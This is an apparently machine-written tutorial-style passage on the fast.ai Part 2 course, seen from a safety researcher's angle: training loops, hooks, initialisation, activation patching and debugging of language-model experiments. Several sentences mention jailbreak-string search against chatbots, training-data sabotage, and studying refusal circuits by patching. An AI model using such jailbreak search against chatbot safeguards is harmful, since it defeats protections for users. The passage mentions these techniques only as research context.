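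Callbacks can also stop part of the training by raising an exception, a signal that normally reports an error. `SingleBatchCB` stops a run after one batch, a quick way to check that the code works at all. The learning-rate finder is also a callback and ends the run the same way once the loss has climbed too far. Unlike fastai's finder, miniai's doesn't restore the original parameters, so the learner has to create a new model before the real training.

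Howard then moves the code for the training steps out of the loop. The Learner, which still fits on a single screen, calls five methods for each batch: `predict`, `get_loss`, `backward`, `step` and `zero_grad`. A callback named `TrainCB` supplies the ordinary version of each, and a student can change one by writing a new callback that inherits the other four.

Howard demonstrates this by changing only `zero_grad`. His version multiplies the gradients by 0.85 instead of resetting them to zero, and PyTorch adds the next gradients to what remains. This is a form of **momentum**, which makes each update depend partly on earlier ones. With the same learning rate and training time, the loss fell from about 0.8 to 0.55, and accuracy rose from about 0.7 to 0.8.

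Although only one method changed between the two versions, the old gradients also make the steps larger. If the gradient stays the same from batch to batch, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 times a single gradient. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger steps. To find out, an experimenter would also have to train the ordinary version at several higher learning rates.

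### An experiment with one changed part

A researcher might want to know whether a model can resist wrong labels in its training data, whether they come from mistakes or sabotage. One idea is to ignore the tenth of each batch with the highest losses, because wrong labels often produce high losses. The sketch below tests this with minai on an image classifier, after the researcher has mislabeled a tenth of the training images. It leaves out the imports, the data loaders `dls` and the function `get_model`, which builds a new network.

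```
class TrimmedCB(TrainCB):
    def get_loss(self, learn):
        xb, yb = learn.batch
        losses = F.cross_entropy(learn.preds, yb, reduction='none')
        if learn.training:
            keep = len(losses) - len(losses)//10
            losses = losses.sort().values[:keep]
        learn.loss = losses.mean()

def run(train_cb, seed):
    set_seed(seed)
    cbs = [train_cb, DeviceCB(),
           MetricsCB(accuracy=MulticlassAccuracy())]
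    learn = Learner(get_model(), dls, F.cross_entropy, lr=0.1, cbs=cbs)
    learn.fit(5)

for seed in range(5):
    run(TrainCB(), seed)
    run(TrimmedCB(), seed)
```

`TrimmedCB` replaces the loss calculation and inherits everything else. For each seed, both models start with the same parameters and get the same batches in the same order. The validation labels are all correct, and both models are scored on every validation image, so their validation scores are comparable. Their training losses aren't comparable, because the trimmed model's loss leaves out the examples with the highest loss.

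The momentum problem comes up here too. Dropping examples with high losses usually makes the gradients smaller, and dropping any examples leaves less data to learn from. A second control could drop a random tenth of each batch. The loader has already shuffled the training images, so the last tenth of a batch is effectively random and the researcher only has to delete `.sort().values`. This also avoids drawing extra random numbers, which would change the order of later batches. If the trimmed version beats both controls, the researcher has better evidence that ignoring high losses helps, although trimming might also discard correct examples of rare types.

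miniai's flexibility has a cost. If someone misspells `get_loss` as `get_losses`, Python treats it as a new method that nothing calls. The inherited `get_loss` runs instead, both models train identically, and the experiment appears to show that trimming has no effect. A simple precaution is to print a line the first time the new method runs. A pair of runs whose results match to the last digit should also arouse suspicion.

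Language-model researchers rarely use miniai, but the Trainer in Hugging Face Transformers also has callbacks, and people often change its loss by overriding a single method. A learner who has built miniai will find Trainer much easier to modify.

### Diffusion models and research papers

Most of the later lessons are about **diffusion models**, which generate images by removing noise. In training, a program takes a real image and mixes in a random amount of noise, and the model learns to predict the noise. For each pixel, the mixture is

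noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.64, an original value of 0.5 and noise of 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, and the model should answer 1, the value of the noise. The loss is the squared error, as in the hand-worked example. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the model predicts and repeats this, often dozens of times.

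Stable Diffusion, the image generator that gives Part 2 its title, adds two networks. One compresses the images, because a 512 by 512 pixel image contains 786,432 numbers and working on all of them would be slow. The other is a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the noise prediction. The course does not build the text encoder.

Learners reimplement several papers. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* supplies the basic method. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* gives a way to generate images from the trained model in fewer steps. Predicting noise is very easy when an image is almost all noise and hard when there is hardly any, so the third paper, by Karras and colleagues in 2022, has the model predict a blend of the clean image and the noise that depends on how noisy the input is.

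The class also discusses papers without rebuilding them in full. Lesson 10 includes three that had come out within the previous week. In lesson 11, Howard walks through *DiffEdit*, a paper on editing images with text, and the course page advises readers to grasp the main idea without dwelling on every detail. The page also links to a guide to mathematical symbols and flashcards for Greek letters, which remove a real obstacle for programmers who don't know the notation.

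To rebuild a method from a paper, the learner has to work out the shape of every tensor, find settings that the paper mentions only in an appendix, and choose any that it leaves out. These skills are useful in safety research, where new results are often released as a paper and some untidy code.

The course mostly tests its versions of published methods on small, simple images, not the datasets in the original papers. This can show a learner that a method works, but to reproduce a published number, they have to use the paper's data and metric and examine any remaining gap as carefully as in the pet-classifier rewrite.

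### Which lessons are useful for safety research

According to the lesson titles in Wailes's *Fast.ai*, lessons 10 to 14 and 16 to 18 mainly cover the foundations, and most of the rest cover images.

| Lessons | Main content | Value for safety experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Overview of Stable Diffusion | Watch the explanation of gradients, skip the image tools |
| 10 | Image pipeline, then Python and random numbers | Second half only |
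| 11–12 | Matrix multiplication, broadcasting, GPU | High, but clustering is optional |
| 13–14 | Backpropagation, modules, data, optimisers | Very high |
| 15 | Autoencoders | Low |
| 16–17 | Learner, callbacks, activations, initialisation | Very high |
| 18 | Optimisers and ResNets | First topic only |
| 19, 21–23, 25 | Diffusion and super-resolution | Low, unless the research is on image models |
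| 20 | Mixed precision | Useful, since most language models use it |
| 24 | Attention and transformers | High |

Mixed precision means doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which saves time and memory. It also causes small rounding differences, so two runs of the same language model may not give exactly the same answers.

Lesson 9 teaches an idea that is useful beyond image generation. Howard imagines a model that gives the probability that a picture shows a handwritten digit. He uses the gradient to change the picture's 784 pixels, rather than the model's parameters, so that the probability rises. *Practical Deep Learning For Coders 2022, Lesson 9*, a student's notes, sets out the steps. Researchers use the same method to make images that fool a classifier, and a related one to find strings of text that get a chatbot to answer harmful requests.

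The best argument for taking the diffusion lessons anyway is that they apply the foundations to something difficult. Strick van Linschoten (2022), in *Deep learning tricks all the way down*, had little interest in Stable Diffusion itself but valued it as a way to learn the principles of deep learning and how to do research. That is a good reason to finish the course if image generation sounds fun. Someone who wants to study language models can get the same kind of practice on a more relevant subject by reproducing a small safety paper, which may have published code to compare against.

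Hardware is another reason to stop before the diffusion lessons. The digit experiments run on almost any computer, but training in Part 2 may need 16 to 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to the lesson 9 notes. People who prefer reading can start with *A fastai Learner from Scratch*, the last main chapter of the course book, which builds a similar framework with far more code than explanation. A reader who can follow the chapter and change its training loop can probably skip the earlier videos and go straight to the lessons on activations and attention.

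## Finding out why a network fails to learn

Learners who write their own training code also have to find their own bugs. Many bugs cause no error message, like the missing gradient reset in lesson 3. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave more examples in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). A programmer who mirrors the training photos but forgets to swap the labels "left" and "right" may still get a fairly good model. Accidentally capping the loss instead of the gradients makes training ignore the hardest examples. An off-by-one error can include the token that a language model has to predict in its input.

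Parts of the post have aged. Karpathy was sceptical of pretraining image models on unlabelled data, for example, which has since become common. The debugging steps are still sound, and they go well with the activation plots that Howard teaches in Part 2:

| Check | Healthy result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at the inputs as the model receives them | recognisable examples with the right labels | Karpathy; fastai's `show_batch` does part of it |
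| 2. Measure the loss before training | the logarithm of the number of classes | Karpathy |
| 3. Train on one small batch | a loss close to zero | Karpathy |
| 4. Inspect the activations | a similar spread in every layer | Part 2, lessons 16 and 17 |

The order saves time, because strange activations mean little if the photos going in are already wrong.

### Inputs, starting loss and a single batch

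The right place to check the data is just before `model(xb)`, after all the resizing, cropping and rescaling. Karpathy calls this the only "source of truth". fastai's `show_batch` displays the altered photos, but it undoes the normalisation first so that people can recognise them, so it can't show whether the normalisation is missing or wrong. One more line of code prints the smallest and largest values in the batch, which should lie between about −2.1 and 2.6 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. If they run from 0 to 255, the program hasn't rescaled the pixel values.

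The second check is the starting loss, which should be near ln 37 for the 37 classes in the pet-classifier rewrite. With ten classes, it should be near ln 10, or 2.30. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an untrained copy should start near ln 50,257, or 10.8. A much higher loss means the untrained model assigns high probability to wrong answers, while a much lower one suggests that the answers are leaking into its input.

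A pretrained model should do far better than an untrained one from the start. GPT-2 has a loss of roughly 3 to 4 on ordinary English, so if it starts at 10.8, the program probably never loaded the trained parameters. Slides from the Czech Technical University list this first among three common problems with trained models, followed by forgetting to call `model.eval()` and preparing the inputs incorrectly.

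These values are also useful during training. In *Pytorch Hooks* (2023), a learner working through lesson 16 trained a ten-class image model for one epoch and got a validation loss of 2.304 and an accuracy of exactly 10 per cent. The model was giving all ten classes nearly the same probability for every image.

When the classes are uneven, a model can improve on the starting loss without learning anything from its inputs. For example, a probe trained on 900 true statements and 100 false ones starts with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. It can bring the loss down to 0.33 by giving every statement a 10 per cent probability of being false, and the curve will look like successful training. Karpathy recommends training a second model with every input set to zero. If the real model does no better than this one, it isn't using its inputs.

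The third check is to train the model repeatedly on a few examples, perhaps only two, until it has memorised them. Almost any network can do this, so failure nearly always means a bug. For instance, the optimiser may not have received all the parameters, or the labels may be paired with different photos on each pass. In 2018 Karpathy put skipping this check first in a list of common mistakes.

The loss can't always reach zero. If four texts start with the same token and then diverge, the model can't determine from the input which continuation comes next, so the loss for that prediction can't fall below ln 4, or 1.39. Averaged over 32 predictions per text, that leaves a minimum loss of 0.04.

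A model can also pass this check when something is badly wrong. It can memorise incorrect labels as easily as correct ones, and a language model that sees the next token will reach zero loss even faster. To rule out the second problem, a researcher can change the last token of a text and run the model again. The predictions at earlier positions should stay the same. *neural net checklist*, a small PyTorch package, automates several such tests, including one that checks whether one example in a batch affects the output for another. Models with batch normalisation fail that test in training mode by design.

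### How hooks work

Activations are harder to inspect than inputs because the model computes them and then throws most of them away. In *Lesson 16*, Howard first rewrites the model so that it saves some statistics after every layer. He then replaces this with PyTorch's hooks, which work on any model without changes to its code:

1. The programmer writes a function with three arguments, which fastai's *Model hooks* page describes as the layer, its input and its output.
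2. `register_forward_hook` attaches the function to a layer and returns a handle.
3. The model runs as usual. When the layer has computed its output, PyTorch calls the function before the next layer starts.
4. The function saves whatever the programmer wants to keep. If it returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the layer's output.
5. `handle.remove()` detaches the function.

This example records the mean of a layer's activations, their standard deviation (the "spread") and the share that are almost zero:

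```
stats = []

def record(layer, inputs, output):
    a = output.detach()
    near_zero = (a.abs() < 0.01).float().mean()
    stats.append((a.mean().item(), a.std().item(), near_zero.item()))

handle = model[0].register_forward_hook(record)
model(xb)
handle.remove()
```

Step 4 lets hooks replace a layer's output, and many interpretability experiments rely on this. Howard therefore isn't quite right when he compares hooks to miniai's callbacks and tells the class that hooks can't change things.

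The last step, removing the hook, is easy to forget, especially in a notebook. A leftover hook that only records statistics wastes memory, but one that changes activations keeps changing them in every later run. If someone runs the same notebook cell twice, PyTorch attaches the hook twice, so a hook that adds something to the activations adds it twice. Howard's version removes the hooks automatically at the end of a `with` block.

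### What the activations reveal

Howard's example is a small convolutional network that sorts greyscale pictures of clothes into ten categories. He deliberately trains it at a high learning rate, 0.6, because a network that can learn with large steps is usually training stably. The loss falls for a while and then training collapses.

The loss curve shows when this happened, and the hooks show more of what went wrong. In every layer, the activations started close to zero, grew exponentially and crashed. They did this several times. After about 30 batches, nearly all the activations were close to zero with almost no spread, so the network was producing much the same output for every picture.

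Means and spreads leave out a lot, so Howard also has the hook count how many activations fall into each of 50 ranges of absolute value. He turns each batch's counts into a column of coloured pixels and puts the columns side by side. A healthy layer looks like a smooth gradient that barely changes from left to right. The failing network has a thick yellow band along the bottom, where the smallest values are. A simpler plot shows the share of activations in the two lowest ranges. In the last layer, that share was close to 100 per cent almost from the start.

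Some zeros are normal, because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero. If its inputs are centred on zero, about half its outputs will be zero. A share of 95 per cent is a much worse sign. Howard advises stopping and restarting any run in which the activations rise and crash early on, because the model will probably never recover.

One learner used the same plots to explain a training delay in the diffusion lessons. In *Lesson 24 official topic*, the learner reports that a popular way of setting the starting parameters left the noise-predicting model stuck at a loss of 1 for some time. A model that always predicts zero would have roughly the same loss, because the targets have a variance of about 1. The layer statistics were "all over the place" until the means settled at zero, and the loss started to fall only after that. The learner concluded that the model first had to learn to compensate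 for extremely large activations.

The method also works on transformers. Weights & Biases' *Visualize Failure* applies fastai's version of these hooks to minGPT, a small GPT-style model, with starting parameters ten times too large and with learning rates too high or too low. Karpathy's lecture *Building makemore Part 3* covers similar plots and adds two, for the gradients and for the size of each update relative to the parameters. It's a good alternative for people who would rather learn this on text.

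### Why the starting scale matters

The crashes in Howard's example have a lot to do with the random numbers that the network starts from. Each output of a linear layer is a sum of products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the n inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance v. Each product then has variance v. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and y has variance nv and standard deviation √(nv).

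With 100 inputs and weights of variance 1, the spread is √100 = 10. Each further layer multiplies it by ten, so after k layers it is 10ᵏ. The largest number that fits in PyTorch's usual 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the activations overflow near the 39th layer. PyTorch records them as infinite, and adding a positive infinity to a negative one gives NaN ("not a number"). Howard runs this experiment with 50 layers in lesson 17 and gets only NaNs.

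He then makes the weights a hundred times smaller. The spread now shrinks tenfold per layer. By the 50th layer it would be 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for the format to represent, so every activation is zero.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* describes a network with only ten hidden layers that fails to learn. Each layer has 256 activations, and the starting weights have a spread of 0.01. Each layer multiplies the spread of the activations by √256 × 0.01 = 0.16, even before any loss from the nonlinear steps. After ten layers, only a hundred-millionth of the original variation between inputs is left. The loss was still 2.30 after ten epochs of training.

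To keep the spread at 1, nv has to equal 1, so the variance of the weights should be 1/n. With 100 inputs, the weights should have a spread of 0.1. This is the course's version of Glorot or Xavier initialisation. The original paper uses the average of the number of inputs and outputs in place of n.

A ReLU changes the calculation because it sets negative inputs to zero. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance s, their mean square is also s, and setting the negative half to zero reduces it to s/2. The next layer's variance depends on this mean square, so it becomes nv × s/2. To keep the variance the same from layer to layer, nv/2 has to equal 1, which gives a weight variance of **2/n**. This is called He or Kaiming initialisation. With a weight variance of 1/n instead, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer and falls to about a 30-millionth of its original size after 50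 layers.

Switching to 2/n got Howard's clothes classifier to about 70 per cent accuracy, but the activations were still unstable. He had forgotten that the rule assumes inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The pictures had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so their mean square was 0.28² + 0.35² = 0.20. The rule keeps the activations about the same size as the inputs, so they started out at less than half the intended size (√0.20 = 0.45) in every layer. Normalising the pictures raised the accuracy to 85 per cent.

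### Setting the scale by measurement

The 2/n rule applies to ReLUs, and a network with a different nonlinear step needs a new derivation. The course page for lesson 17, *Initialization/normalization*, lists layer-wise sequential unit variance (LSUV), a technique that avoids the derivation. LSUV comes from *All You Need Is a Good Init* by Dmytro Mishkin and Jiri Matas. Catanzarite (2019), in *Fastai Lesson 11 Review*, describes it as "data-driven weights initialization".

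Howard's version runs one batch through the network and uses a hook to measure the mean and spread of the first layer's output. It divides the layer's weights by the spread, subtracts the mean from its biases and measures again, repeating this until the mean is about 0 and the spread about 1. Then it moves to the next layer. In the lecture, the first layer started with a mean of −0.13 and a spread of 0.46. The procedure took almost no time, and the trained network reached 86 per cent accuracy without any formula for the starting weights.

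LSUV sets the scale only once, and training can change it again. **Normalisation layers** correct it on every forward pass. Layer normalisation takes all the activations for one example, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. If a layer produces 1, 2, 4 and 18, the mean is 6.25 and the spread 6.87, so the results are −0.76, −0.62, −0.33 and 1.71. Activations ten times as large would give the same four numbers, and that is why a poor starting scale does less damage in a network with these layers. The layer then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so that training can still choose a different scale. (In transformers, each activation usually has its own pair.)

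Howard's classifier reached 87 per cent with layer normalisation. He got about the same by changing the ReLU so that its output could average zero. These are single runs, so they don't show which of the later methods is best, but all of them clearly beat the 70 per cent he got before normalising the pictures.

Howard says that in some ways this is "the only thing that matters", which is an exaggeration even for image models. Trained language models also don't fit the target of mean 0 and spread 1. In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the **residual stream**. This total tends to grow from layer to layer, and a few activations can be hundreds of times larger than the rest, so someone applying Howard's standard would wrongly conclude that a working chat model was broken.

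### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

The hook is the most useful part of these lessons for a safety researcher because it can change activations as well as record them. In **activation patching**, the researcher saves an activation from the model's run on one prompt and inserts it into the run on another.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with facts about landmarks. A model should complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and the same sentence about the Louvre with "Paris". The code below saves the activations at the last token of the Louvre prompt and inserts them into the Colosseum prompt, one layer at a time. It measures the difference between the model's **logits** (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) for the two cities.

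```
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
rome, paris = tok.encode(" Rome")[0], tok.encode(" Paris")[0]
saved = {}

def hidden(output):
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

def save(layer, inputs, output):
    saved["act"] = hidden(output)[:, -1].clone()

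def patch(layer, inputs, output):
    hidden(output)[:, -1] = saved["act"]

def run(text, layer, hook):
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt")).logits[0, -1]
    handle.remove()
    return (logits[rome] - logits[paris]).item()

for i, layer in enumerate(model.transformer.h):
    run("The Louvre is in the city of", layer, save)
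    print(i, run("The Colosseum is in the city of", layer, patch))
```

Suppose the difference is 4 for the Colosseum and −3 for the Louvre, and patching layer 8 changes the Colosseum's difference to −1.6. The patch has moved it by 5.6 out of a possible 7, or 80 per cent of the way. Both prompts end in "of", so patching the last position in early layers should have little effect. The effect grows at the layers where information about the landmark reaches that position.

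Two control runs can catch most mistakes in such code. Patching a prompt with its own activation should change nothing. Patching the last of GPT-2's 12 layers should give exactly the Louvre prompt's score, because the remaining steps process each token separately.

The result depends on how the two prompts differ. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find the parts that represent the language. Neither would find a part that only represents that the answer should be a place, because that is true of every prompt. The landmarks' names may also have different numbers of tokens, so anyone who patches a position other than the last has to check that it holds the corresponding word in both prompts.

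The direction matters too, because swapping activations the other way can give a different result. Inserting activations from the Louvre prompt tests whether the original ones were necessary for the answer "Rome". Inserting the Colosseum's activations into a run on the Louvre prompt tests whether they are sufficient to produce "Rome". If two components both have to work, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either is enough, damaging one has no effect because the other still works. Some models also have backup components that become active when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which these backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the main component looked much less important than it was.

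They recommend the logit difference as a measure because probabilities can mislead. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27 to 73 per cent, while an equal rise from −6.9 to −4.9 increases it only from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial success, so it's best to check both logits separately. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of measure and method could change which parts of a model seemed important. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and recommended replacing words in the prompt instead of adding random noise.

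A safety researcher could use the same code to study refusals, with a harmful request and a similarly worded harmless one. The score would be the difference in logits between the first token of a typical refusal and that of a typical answer.

### TransformerLens and nnsight

Researchers seldom write all their hooks by hand. TransformerLens, a library that Nanda started, places hooks throughout a language model and gives them names, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5. The landmark experiment takes only a few lines with `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`, the two main commands in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*.

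Many tutorials are now slightly out of date. TransformerLens 3.0, announced in April (TransformerLens, 2026), introduced a new model loader, TransformerBridge, which supports about 9,000 models. It replaces HookedTransformer, which TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists for removal in the next major version. The two main commands work as before, but the activations may differ. By default, HookedTransformer merges some of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights and centres them, while TransformerBridge keeps the original Hugging Face weights. The model's predictions are equivalent, but a probe trained on activations from one loader may fail on those from the other. TransformerBridge has a compatibility mode for people who need the old activations.

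nnsight takes a different approach. The researcher writes code that reads or changes activations as if the model were running line by line, and the library carries it out during the forward pass. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) pairs it with a shared service that hosts large open-weight models, so a researcher can run the same kind of experiment on a model that is too big for their own GPU.

A learner who has written the landmark experiment in plain PyTorch can check either library against that script. If the data loaders and settings match, the numbers should agree up to rounding.

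### When the model runs but the experiment is wrong

Initialisation is rarely the problem with a pretrained language model, because training has already set its parameters. The main exceptions are new parts, such as a classifier head or extra tokens in the vocabulary. With LoRA, a common method in the PEFT library, the added parameters have no effect at first, so the first loss should match the original model's loss on the same text. Comparing the two is a handy version of the second check.

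Errors are more likely in the code around the model. They are hard to spot because a good language model produces fluent text even when its input is malformed. Neither the course nor Karpathy's post covers these errors.

Chat models use special tokens to mark whose turn it is, and each family of models has its own. Hugging Face tokenisers come with a template that adds them. If a researcher builds the prompts by hand and leaves these tokens out, the model may refuse less often, because its safety training used the proper format. If the original model's test script uses the template and the fine-tuned model's script doesn't, the researcher could easily blame fine-tuning for the drop in refusals. The researcher can check for this by converting the final token IDs back into text, special tokens included, and comparing the result with the template's output for the same conversation. Typical mistakes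 are two beginning-of-text tokens, a missing marker for the start of the assistant's reply, and a default system prompt that the template added unnoticed.

Spaces can also cause tokenisation errors. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "Rome" with a space in front is a different token from "Rome" without one, which is why the code above includes the space. If a script looks up the wrong version, it will compare two probabilities that are both close to zero and still produce a chart that looks normal. A prompt that ends in a space causes a similar problem, because the next word's token would normally include that space. Printing the model's ten most likely next tokens for a few prompts exposes both problems, because the answers that the script scores should usually be among those ten.

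Attention masks are another possible source of error. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the program fills up the short ones with padding tokens, and the attention mask keeps the model from using the padding. One can test the mask by running a prompt alone and then in a batch with longer prompts. The next-token logits should agree up to rounding. When the model generates text, the padding has to go on the left, because otherwise the shorter prompts end in padding and the model continues from there.

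Fine-tuning often uses a second mask, which limits the loss to the assistant's replies. If a conversation has 400 tokens from the user and 100 from the assistant, then without this mask 80 per cent of the loss comes from predicting the user's tokens. In the flattery experiment, the model would mostly learn to imitate users who enjoy films. Some scripts mask too much by using the end-of-text token as padding and masking every copy of it, so the model never learns to stop. The researcher can check for both mistakes by printing only the tokens that count towards the loss, which should be the replies, each with its closing marker.

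Karpathy's single-batch check can test all of this at once. The researcher fine-tunes the model on four conversations until it has memorised the replies, then gives it the same four openings through the evaluation script, always taking the most likely token. The model should reproduce the replies and then stop. If the training loss is near zero but the replies differ, the training and evaluation code probably prepare the text differently.

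This can't reveal a bad grader, so the grader needs its own test. Besides grading a sample by hand, a researcher can write a dozen answers whose correct grades are obvious, including an empty one, one that breaks off halfway and one that apologises and then complies. For questions with definite answers, the researcher can also pair each answer with the wrong question and grade it again. Nearly all should fail, and if most still pass, the grader is responding to style or confidence. The researcher should also count the answers that reached the length limit, because a model may run out of tokens while reasoning, before it gives its answer, and the grader will record that as a mistake.

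## Moving from images and tables to language models

Someone who has built a language model can spot errors in tokens, masks and chat formats much more easily, but learners don't build a modern one in either part of the course. They fine-tune a pretrained transformer in lesson 4, and the course book shows how to build an older kind of language model from scratch. In Part 2 they implement attention, the step that moves information between tokens in a transformer, but they use it to generate images.

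### Matching phrases from patents

Lesson 4 uses data from a Kaggle competition about searching patents, where two inventors may describe the same thing in different words. Each of the 36,473 training examples has two phrases, a code for the technical field, and a similarity score from 0 to 1. In field A47 (furniture and household articles), "abatement" and "abatement of pollution" score 0.5.

Howard (2022), in the notebook *Getting started with NLP for absolute beginners*, joins the pieces into one text:

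```
TEXT1: A47; TEXT2: abatement of pollution; ANC1: abatement
```

The model was not pretrained on this format, so it learns what the labels mean during fine-tuning. The tokeniser splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole but breaking "ornithorhynchus", from the scientific name of the platypus, into five pieces.

The model is a small version of DeBERTa, a transformer from Microsoft. Learners give it a new head with a single output, the similarity score, and fine-tune the whole model for four epochs with Hugging Face's Trainer. The notebook sets the learning rate, schedule and weight decay explicitly, so learners see more of the training setup than they did with the bird classifier, although Trainer still runs the loop. The predictions correlate with the true scores at about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The notebook clips predictions below 0 to 0 and those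 above 1 to 1.

This is good practice in loading a language model with the right tokeniser, which every language-model experiment needs. But DeBERTa can't write text. It belongs to the same family as BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words. Ontario Tech University's *Foundations of Transformer-Based Language Modeling* explains that every position in such models can draw on every other, including later ones. A learner who finishes lesson 4 has fine-tuned a transformer but hasn't used one to predict the next token or generate an answer.

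The notebook also holds back a random quarter of the examples for validation. There are only 733 different first phrases, each with about 50 partners, so nearly all the first phrases appear in both the training and validation sets. The competition's hidden test used new first phrases. Howard fixed this in a follow-up notebook, *Iterate like a grandmaster!*, by holding back a quarter of the first phrases with all their partners. Someone with 50 variations on each of a few harmful requests should likewise keep all the variations of a request in the same set.

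### The recurrent model in the course book

The book's language model is trained on the first 10,000 numbers written out in English, which makes the data easy to read and the training very fast. A program that always guessed "thousand" would get 15 per cent of the next words right. The first version of the model predicts each next word from the previous three and gets 49 per cent right.

The book's language model is a **recurrent network**, which reads one token at a time and keeps a list of activations called the hidden state. After each token, it computes a new state from the old state and that token, using the same parameters every time. The book then improves the model step by step, first keeping the state from one stretch of text to the next, then predicting after every word instead of every third, and finally replacing the simple update with an LSTM, which has extra parameters to control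 what the state keeps and forgets. These changes raise accuracy above 80 per cent.

Another chapter trains an LSTM on film reviews and has it continue the phrase "I liked this movie because". It introduces **temperature**, a number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 per cent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 per cent chance at 0.5. Chatbot evaluations use the same setting, and results from two models tested at different temperatures aren't directly comparable.

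Recurrent networks have two drawbacks that helped transformers replace them. The hidden state has a fixed size, however long the text, and training has to go through the tokens in order because each state depends on the last. A transformer can access any earlier token directly and can process a whole training text at once. Recurrent networks are more convenient in one way, because they process text from left to right and so have no access to the word they are meant to predict. Readers of the book therefore have no reason to think about hiding it.

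### Attention without words

The image generator in Part 2 relies mostly on convolutions, which combine nearby pixels, so it has trouble matching distant parts of an image, such as the two sleeves of a shirt. In lesson 24, Howard adds **self-attention**, which lets every location in the image collect information from every other. The code first flattens the image, so a 16 by 16 grid becomes a list of 256 locations, each with its own activations. These locations have the same role as tokens in a language model.

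The course page for lesson 24 also lists multi-headed attention and sine and cosine embeddings. A **head** is one of several copies of attention that run in parallel, each on its own share of the activations. Howard drew the heads on the wrong axis of the matrix in the original video and later uploaded a corrected version, according to *Lesson 24 official topic*. The axis matters because, if the heads divided up the locations, each would process only part of the image, and attention might never relate one sleeve to the other.

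To check the hand-written layer, the class copies its parameters into the equivalent layer from Hugging Face's diffusers library and compares the outputs. A later version of diffusers replaced that layer, which broke the notebook, and a learner posted the changes that make the outputs match again.

The sine and cosine embeddings can confuse people who already know a little about language models, because the original transformer used them to mark each token's position. In lesson 24, they encode how much noise is in the image generator's input. Position comes up in lesson 25, where the model adds a learned list of numbers to each location before the transformer blocks.

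At the start of that lesson, Howard said he was leaving CLIP, the model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, "for the next part of the course". CLIP involves language, and GPT-4 had come out while the course was running, so he wanted to cover language properly first. He ended the lesson by saying it was time to "start figuring out how on earth GPT-4 works". More than three years later, the next part hasn't appeared, and the course still ends with lesson 25.

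Because the course did not build CLIP's text encoder, the last piece of an image generator, learners also missed the chance to write most of a GPT-style model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) describes the encoder as a transformer with GPT-2's modifications and masked attention.

### From lesson 24 to a decoder-only transformer

For each token, attention multiplies the activations by three learned matrices to produce a **query**, a **key** and a **value**. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value the information it passes on. If Q, K and V hold these for all the tokens, one per row, then

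Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax, the step that also turns logits into probabilities, uses powers of e to make each row a set of weights that add up to 1. Each token then receives the weighted average of the values.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Each query and key in GPT-2 has 64 numbers. If these are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √64 = 8, by the same calculation as for a layer's starting weights. If two scores are 8 and 0, softmax gives the first 99.97 per cent of the weight. Dividing them by 8 gives 1 and 0, and the first then gets 73 per cent, which makes the weights easier to adjust in training.

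In GPT-2, the attention scores have to be divided by 8, the square root of the head dimension, before the softmax. LP's annotated GPT-2 code in *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes* is a helpful guide to this material and does this correctly, but the formula printed above the code divides after the softmax. That would leave the softmax's inputs unscaled and make each row of attention weights add up to 1/8 instead of 1.

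Lesson 24's attention uses the same formula, and a decoder-only transformer adds a **causal mask**:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

M is 0 where a token looks at itself or an earlier token and −∞ where it looks at a later one. Since e to the power of −∞ is 0, later tokens get no weight. Take the text "The film dragged" and suppose that all the scores are equal:

| Token | Weights without the mask | Weights with the mask |
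|---|---|---|
| The | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| film | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| dragged | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

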